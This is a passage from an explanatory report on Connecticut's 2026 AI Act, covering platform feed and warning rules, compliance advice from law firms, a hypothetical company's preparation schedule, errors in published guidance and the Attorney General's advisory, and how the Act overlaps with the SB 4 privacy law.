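| Limits on companions and tools for parents (section 6) | What the operator knows or has reason to believe | The extra rules do not apply without a reason to believe the user is a minor |
| Personalized feed (section 39) | An age check by reasonable and feasible methods | The platform presumes the user is an adult if it made a proper check |
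| Notifications and default settings (section 39) | The user's actual age | The text gives no presumption |
| Health warning (section 39) | Whether the platform has reasonably determined that the user is an adult | The platform must show the warning |

A platform that tried and failed to determine someone's age could therefore show that person a personalized feed, but only after a 30-second warning. The hobby forum would have to show the warning to all its Connecticut users or find out which of them were adults. The daily wait would irritate many adults, so platforms have a strong reason to check ages.

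#### Private suits over section 39

The law firms WilmerHale and BCLP say that only the Attorney General can enforce section 39. The text contains no such limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum and Wiggin and Dana recognize. Users of free platforms who sued would still struggle to show a financial loss.

### Court challenges to similar laws

Platforms can challenge section 39 under the First Amendment because it restricts access to lawful speech and makes companies publish the government's messages. When Lamont signed the Act, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that courts had recently blocked a comparable one-hour limit in Virginia and a Colorado law requiring social media warnings. But Sidley reports that a federal district court refused to block California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, one of the laws states have used as models for restricting personalized feeds.

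Those rulings do not bind courts in Connecticut, but they suggest that some parts of section 39 are more likely to survive a legal challenge than others. The rule on feeds and parental consent has the best chance because it resembles the California law. The state can also argue that the rule regulates how a platform chooses posts for a child, who can still find the same posts through search and followed accounts.

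The one-hour limit is more vulnerable because it restricts a teenager's access to lawful speech for the rest of the day, though Connecticut could point out that it applies only to personalized recommendations and that a parent can change it. The warning may be the weakest part. A platform might accept a short factual label, but this one covers most of the screen for 30 seconds and carries a message about the platform's product that the company may dispute.

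A court could block the warning and the time limit but leave the feed rule in force. The feed rule is the part of section 39 most likely to survive a challenge, so a platform that waited for a ruling before starting work on age checks and parental consent would risk being unprepared to comply.

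## How companies were told to prepare, and what they did before October 1

Lawyers mostly told companies to prepare for the Act by listing their AI tools, questioning their vendors and drafting notices. There is much less public evidence of what companies did. Some guidance described rules that are not in the enacted text, and the Attorney General's advisory left out most of the duties that began on October 1, 2026.

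### What the law firms advised

Most of the advice dates from May to July 2026. On May 4, Schwartz told employers to start mapping their "talent systems, templates, and vendor contracts". Nixon Peabody (2026) advised them to check each tool against the Act's definition, draft notices, document bias testing and update their procedures for layoff notices. Proskauer also told companies to start by finding out which AI tools they use. Summa recommended involving the human resources, legal and privacy teams.

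K&L Gates advises employers to list their tools, identify the covered uses, review their vendor agreements and assign internal owners by the end of September 2026. It recommends drafting disclosures and notices by the end of the year, nine months before the hiring notices become mandatory.

These firms were advising employers, so they concentrated on hiring, discrimination and layoffs. A human resources department could follow all their advice without checking whether the company's app needed a subscription notice or a watermark. Morrison Foerster addressed AI developers and service providers as well as employers. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) told companies to audit their chatbots too. ComplianceHub (2026), a guidance website, warned in August that one person in a company was unlikely to be responsible for everything that took effect on October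 1.

Advice from May also predated a change in the law. Faegre Drinker described the original subscription rule on June 1, and the governor signed its replacement the next day.

### How one company could have prepared

Suppose a New Haven company has 240 employees and sells a language-learning app by subscription. The app has 1.4 million monthly users. Its speaking tutor uses a voice model that the company built, and it remembers earlier conversations. The company also buys software that ranks its job applicants. If it had started on July 6, 2026, it could have taken these steps:

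| Step | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a coordinator and ask each department to name a contact | First week of July | A list of people who must answer questions |
| 2. List every tool and product that the Act might cover | July | An inventory, including tools that staff use without formal approval |
| 3. Record the company's role and its connection to Connecticut for each item | Late July | A list of the rules that apply |
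| 4. Add start dates and an owner for each duty | Late July | A calendar |
| 5. Write to vendors | August | Written answers, or a record of who has not replied |
| 6. Finish the work due on October 1 | By September 30 | A subscription notice, marked audio, a revised layoff letter and a bias test |
| 7. Prepare for the later duties | From October | A safety protocol for the tutor by January 1, 2027, and hiring notices by October 1, 2027 |

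K&L Gates leaves assigning internal owners to the end of its first phase. This company would do better to involve every department at the start, because its engineers have to mark the tutor's speech, which may take most of the 12 weeks.

After step 4, its inventory might look like this:

| Item | Company's role | Connecticut connection | First date | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks applicants | Deployer | Hires people in New Haven | October 1, 2026, for discrimination claims; October 1, 2027, for notices | Human resources |
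| Personal subscriptions | Subscription provider | Sells to Connecticut residents | October 1, 2026 | Billing |
| The tutor's generated speech | Producer of a generative AI system | Residents can use the app | October 1, 2026 | Engineering |
| The tutor's conversations | Probably the operator of an AI companion | People use the tutor in Connecticut | January 1, 2027 | Product |
| Layoff notices | Employer large enough for the federal rules | Would notify the state Labor Department | October 1, 2026 | Human resources and finance |

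The inventory also shows that sections 2 and 39 do not apply to the company, because it does not train very large models and its app has no feed of users' posts.

The entry for the tutor's conversations is the least certain, because it is doubtful that the exclusion for narrow tools applies if learners practise by talking about their day. The company should record how it interpreted the exclusion and why, so that the product team can reconsider that interpretation when it adds a feature.

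#### Questions for vendors

The vendor of the ranking software owes the company no information under section 8 until October 2027, so in its August letter the company has to rely on the contract or the vendor's goodwill. The company could ask what data the software uses and where the data comes from, when the vendor last tested for bias, and when the vendor will supply the details for the hiring notice.

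The Act's later duty requires developers to give an employer everything it needs for its disclosures, subject to the protection for trade secrets. This is stricter than Robinson Cole's description, which says the duty applies if developers "have the information". A vendor would have trouble defending itself by saying it never recorded where its data came from.

Hartford Business Journal warned that small businesses may lack the technical knowledge or resources to hold vendors to account. A company with 240 employees may have little influence over a large vendor until its contract comes up for renewal. According to the law firm Shipman & Goodwin, cited in 商傳媒's Chinese-language report *AI法規九天後上路 企業卻高估供應商合規能力* (2026), the employer bears any compliance risk its vendor contract does not cover, for example if the vendor has not promised to supply bias audit results or technical documents.

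#### Records

The Hartford Business Journal article also stresses documentation and suggests that companies may need to revise their employee handbooks and vendor policies. For the New Haven company, the most useful records would be the inventory, the vendors' replies and the bias test. Its billing department also needs proof of what each subscriber accepted, which PYMNTS says could help when a customer disputes a card payment.

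### Whether companies need governance programs and risk assessments

Faegre Drinker says companies "must implement governance programs, risk assessments, and clear disclosures". Holland & Knight lawyers Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) disagree about the employment rules. In *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, they say those rules require disclosure but not risk assessments or internal governance.

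The Act's text supports Marmor and her colleagues. Sections 7 to 12 require notices, information from vendors and an explanation when someone withholds information, but they do not require an employer to adopt an AI policy, appoint a committee or assess a tool's risks before using it.

The Act requires impact assessments only from state agencies. Under section 38, an agency that buys AI technology must complete an assessment and post it online at least 60 days before deployment, so a company that sells software to the state may have to help with one. The phrase "risk assessments" also appears in sections 16 and 18, but those sections concern advisers' study of AI misuse and impose no requirements on businesses.

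Some businesses have duties that resemble governance. For example, the operator of an AI companion needs a safety protocol, and a large frontier developer needs a reporting channel. But these duties apply only to particular products and companies, so Faegre Drinker's general statement is wrong.

Its note also describes three protections that are not in the enacted text:

- a mandatory cure period through September 30, 2027;
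- a presumption that a company used reasonable care if it complied with the Act;
- a defense for a company that finds a violation by deliberately testing its system for failures, corrects it within 60 days and follows a recognized risk framework.

The note also refers to "integrators" and to a definition of "algorithmic discrimination", neither of which is in the Act. Both terms may have come from an earlier bill.

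Relying on a protection that wasn't in the law could harm a company more than carrying out a duty that wasn't in it. An unnecessary assessment of its ranking software would cost the New Haven company some money, but it might find a problem worth fixing. If the company left its audio unmarked because it expected a warning first, the Attorney General could sue without giving one.

Marmor and her colleagues also relied partly on an older version of the bill. They describe explanations of adverse decisions, a right to correct data and a safe harbor program, none of which became law. Their conclusion about governance is still correct for the enacted version.

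Faegre Drinker's recommendation is reasonable, although the Act does not penalize an ordinary employer for lacking a governance program. A company that has an inventory, named owners and records of its tests already has a modest one.

### The Attorney General's September advisory

On September 16, 2026, the Connecticut Attorney General published an advisory on the Act and on SB 4, the new privacy law. It says consumers will have additional rights "beginning October 1, 2026". It then makes seven points about the Act, five on chatbots and children and two on employment, without giving any later dates.

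Only one of the seven describes a rule that applied on October 1. This is the ban on using AI to discriminate against employees, which existing law already covered. The advisory also omits four sets of rules that did start that day:

| Rule | In the advisory? | First applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety protocols, parental tools and limits on harmful content | Yes | January 1, 2027 |
| Written notice of automated employment decisions | Yes | October 1, 2027 |
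| Discrimination through AI | Yes | October 1, 2026 |
| Notice and acceptance for AI subscriptions | No | October 1, 2026 |
| Provenance data in generated media | No | October 1, 2026 |
| Disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | No | October 1, 2026 |
| Whistleblower rules for frontier developers | No | October 1, 2026 |

The advisory says the new requirements "include" those it lists, so it does not present the list as complete. A business that used it as a checklist would still have made mistakes. An employer might have sent hiring notices a year early, which would have done no harm, but the New Haven company could have spent September on its tutor's safety protocol and missed the deadlines for its subscriptions and audio.

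Two other passages in the advisory could mislead businesses. It says companies that "offer chatbots to children" need a protocol for self-harm, but section 5 requires one for users of any age, so an app whose terms exclude children would still need it. The advisory also notes that some businesses are exempt from the Connecticut Data Privacy Act, the state's general privacy statute, because of its thresholds, but these do not exempt anyone from SB 5.

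The advisory does not change the Act. If the state accused a company of wilfully violating a duty that the advisory left out, the company could point to the omission, but this would be a weak excuse because the statute was public.

### Other errors in published guidance

Several guides gave dates a year too early. *Nearly 100 Connecticut Laws Take Effect October 1*, by the local radio station WLAD, listed disclosure rules for employers that screen applicants with AI. Littler says developers must start giving employers information on October 1, 2026. Fisher Phillips says that date triggers the "developer-deployer framework". The framework's sections do take effect then, but the duties in them start later.

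These mistakes are easy to make because each section on employment notices is headed "Effective October 1, 2026", and the later date appears only in the text below. An employer that relied on Littler might have demanded information from a vendor in October 2026 and learned that the vendor did not have to provide it for another year.

Tech Jack Solutions' *Connecticut SB 5's October Deadline* says bias testing, as well as disclosure, "takes effect" on October 1, 2026, but the Act does not require bias testing. It also says the AI companion rules start four months after that date, when they actually start three months after. An operator that planned for four months would miss the deadline.

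Other guides described duties that the Act does not impose. Jackson Lewis said the bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, would require opt-outs and explanations of adverse decisions. To offer an opt-out, the New Haven company would need a second hiring process without the ranking software, which could be expensive.

Nine days before the deadline, 商傳媒 reported that employers needed risk management policies, impact assessments and, where feasible, appeals with human review. It called the law "CAIA", a common abbreviation for Colorado's AI law, and the duties it listed resemble those in Colorado's original version. But Colorado had dropped its risk assessment requirement in May, according to Marmor and her colleagues. An employer that followed the report could have prepared an assessment that neither state required.

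ComplianceHub identified a similar source of confusion. It warned that guides and vendors' materials still referred to SB 2, the failed 2025 bill.

If a guide told an employer to ask whether AI "substantially caused" its layoffs, the employer would answer no to the layoff question whenever AI was a minor reason. That answer could be false under the Act's broader "related to" test.

### The privacy law that began at the same time

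SB 4, enacted as Public Act 26-64, amends the Connecticut Data Privacy Act and adds some separate rules. The Attorney General's advisory lists these changes:

- Businesses face limits on "surveillance pricing" and must disclose when they use personal data to set prices.
- Companies that use facial recognition on their premises must post a legible sign with a link or QR code leading to their policy.
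- Genetic testing companies that sell directly to consumers need consent, and consumers control their samples and results.
- Consumers have broader rights to delete profiles that companies built from public information.
- Companies may not sell consumers' precise location data.
- Data brokers must register with the Department of Consumer Protection by January 1, 2027.

The advisory gives October 1 as the general starting date. Since it gives the same date for parts of SB 5 that start later, a company should check the statute for the date of each SB 4 rule.

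News coverage often combined the new AI and data privacy laws. *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (Lockhart, 2026) and *New CT laws on data privacy and AI take effect next month* (Roman, 2026) each covered both. This made sense for consumers, but a business needs a separate checklist for each law because the laws have different tests for who must comply.

The simplest way to tell SB 4 from SB 5 is to look at what the company does with the technology or data. A shop that scans faces at its entrance has to follow SB 4. If the same shop uses software to score applicants' expressions in video interviews, SB 5 applies. The New Haven company would need to consider SB 4 if it used learners' personal data to set each learner's price. Its subscription notice is a separate duty, even though both could appear on the same payment screen.

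The laws also overlap, because SB 4's narrower exclusion for public information could bring more recruiting software under SB 5. A company could sensibly have one privacy lawyer review both laws, as long as it records each law's duties separately.

Many Connecticut businesses already had experience with the privacy statute, according to the Hartford Business Journal. A company that had mapped its personal data for that statute could have started its AI inventory from that map, but it would still have had to add products that generate speech or pictures without using personal data.

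### The case for preparing early and the case for waiting

Companies could not safely put off complying with the October 2026 rules, but they had more freedom to wait on hiring notices, which the law did not require for another year.

#### Federal attempts to override state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Connecticut acted despite an executive order from President Trump that aimed to preempt or penalize burdensome state AI regulation. Marmor and her colleagues wrote in June that the administration might sue to block the Act. The Act does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination", which they noted had drawn legal opposition elsewhere, so opponents had one fewer obvious ground for challenging it.

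An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress could override the Act, or a court could block it, but neither appears to have done so by early December 2026. The South Korean news site Wikitree reported on October 2 that many of the provisions had taken effect the day before (송, 2026, *코네티컷 AI법 10월 시행…해고 때 AI 관련성 공개 의무, 챗봇 규제는 2027년부터*).

The lawsuit that Marmor and her colleagues mention challenged Colorado's law, not Connecticut's. A future challenge to one part of Connecticut's Act would not necessarily affect the others. For example, a platform might win a free speech case over health warnings, and employers would still have to notify applicants.

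#### Colorado's delays

Colorado's experience is the best argument for waiting. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, set it to take effect in February 2026, and then postponed it to June. In May 2026, after the legal challenge, it replaced much of the law and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. An employer that had prepared risk assessments for the first deadline had done work the state no longer required.

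Mondaq reports that Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the revised law by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. Employers may therefore have little or no time between the final rules and the date they must comply. The attorney general must also give 60 days' notice and a chance to correct most violations, whereas Connecticut's cure period is optional.

However, Colorado kept the requirement to tell people before using an automated tool. An employer that had listed its tools and drafted notices could still use most of that work. This suggests companies should start with tasks that almost any version of the law would require.

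Connecticut could also change its rules before October 2027. Section 18 of the Act created a working group that must report by February 1, 2027, and its tasks include proposing new AI legislation. 송 reports that lawmakers have announced plans for further regulation.

#### The cost of separate state programs

The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, describes state AI rules as an "increasingly inconsistent" patchwork. A comparison by Marmor and her colleagues shows how this could affect an employer that hires in California, Colorado and Connecticut. All three require notice before an employer uses an automated tool, but only California requires a risk assessment. Colorado gives people a right to human review of an adverse decision, California lets businesses offer either an appeal or an opt-out, and Connecticut requires none of these.

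The employer could apply the strictest rules in all three states, or it could use one inventory and one basic notice in all three and add the other steps only where required. The first approach would simplify training, but the employer would have to provide appeals to Connecticut applicants who have no legal right to them. The second would usually cost less for an employer with many Connecticut applicants.

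An employer in all three states has another reason to prepare early, because California's and Colorado's rules start in January 2027, nine months before Connecticut requires hiring notices. A company that recruits only in Connecticut has more reason to wait.

For that company, the best compromise is to make the inventory and question vendors early, but leave the final wording of its hiring notices until the summer of 2027, when the legislature will have had time to act on the working group's report. Under K&L Gates's schedule, the company would draft the notices by the end of 2026, which is useful for finding missing information but may mean revising them later. The company should test for bias now, because the discrimination amendments already apply.

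### What companies are known to have done

The evidence that businesses received advice is clearer than the evidence that they followed it. CBIA's *New Workplace Laws Take Effect Oct. 1* told employers to review their use of automated employment technology. The accounting firm Whittlesey supplied the article, which also covered five other changes, including pay ranges in job advertisements and lactation breaks. CBIA's *Employment Law Changes Manufacturers Can’t Ignore* warned manufacturers about several new laws, starting with the one on pay ranges.

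Human resources departments therefore had many rules to prepare for at once. Some may have given AI low priority, especially since the hiring notices were not due until 2027.

The trade press suggested that some companies relied too heavily on vendors. On September 22, *AI law is live in nine days* (Cueto, 2026) told insurance brokers that their clients thought a technology vendor was handling compliance with the law. According to the summary by 商傳媒, many clients had seriously misjudged their vendors' readiness. The summary gives no survey results or number of companies, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem was.

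AI companies' public actions are also hard to attribute to Connecticut's law. OpenAI cited European law when it announced its watermarks, and Anthropic appears to have left its general consumer terms unchanged.

Most preparation would not be visible to the public. The New Haven company's inventory would be an internal spreadsheet, and its letters to vendors would be private. A job applicant could not tell whether the company had tested its ranking software. A rewritten vendor contract would normally become public only if the parties went to court.

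Some later duties will produce better evidence. From January 1, 2027, operators of AI companions must post their safety protocols online, so anyone will be able to see which companies have done so. From October 2027, job applicants should start receiving hiring notices. Researchers can already check whether AI-generated pictures and recordings carry provenance data.

Two months of enforcement could show very little, because an investigation can take longer than that and the Attorney General does not have to announce one when it begins. A worker who filed a discrimination complaint on October 1, 2026, would ordinarily have to wait until March 30, 2027, to request permission to sue on her own. Under Section 35 of the Act, the Attorney General must also appoint a technology fellow, if money is available, to help his office understand AI and support enforcement.
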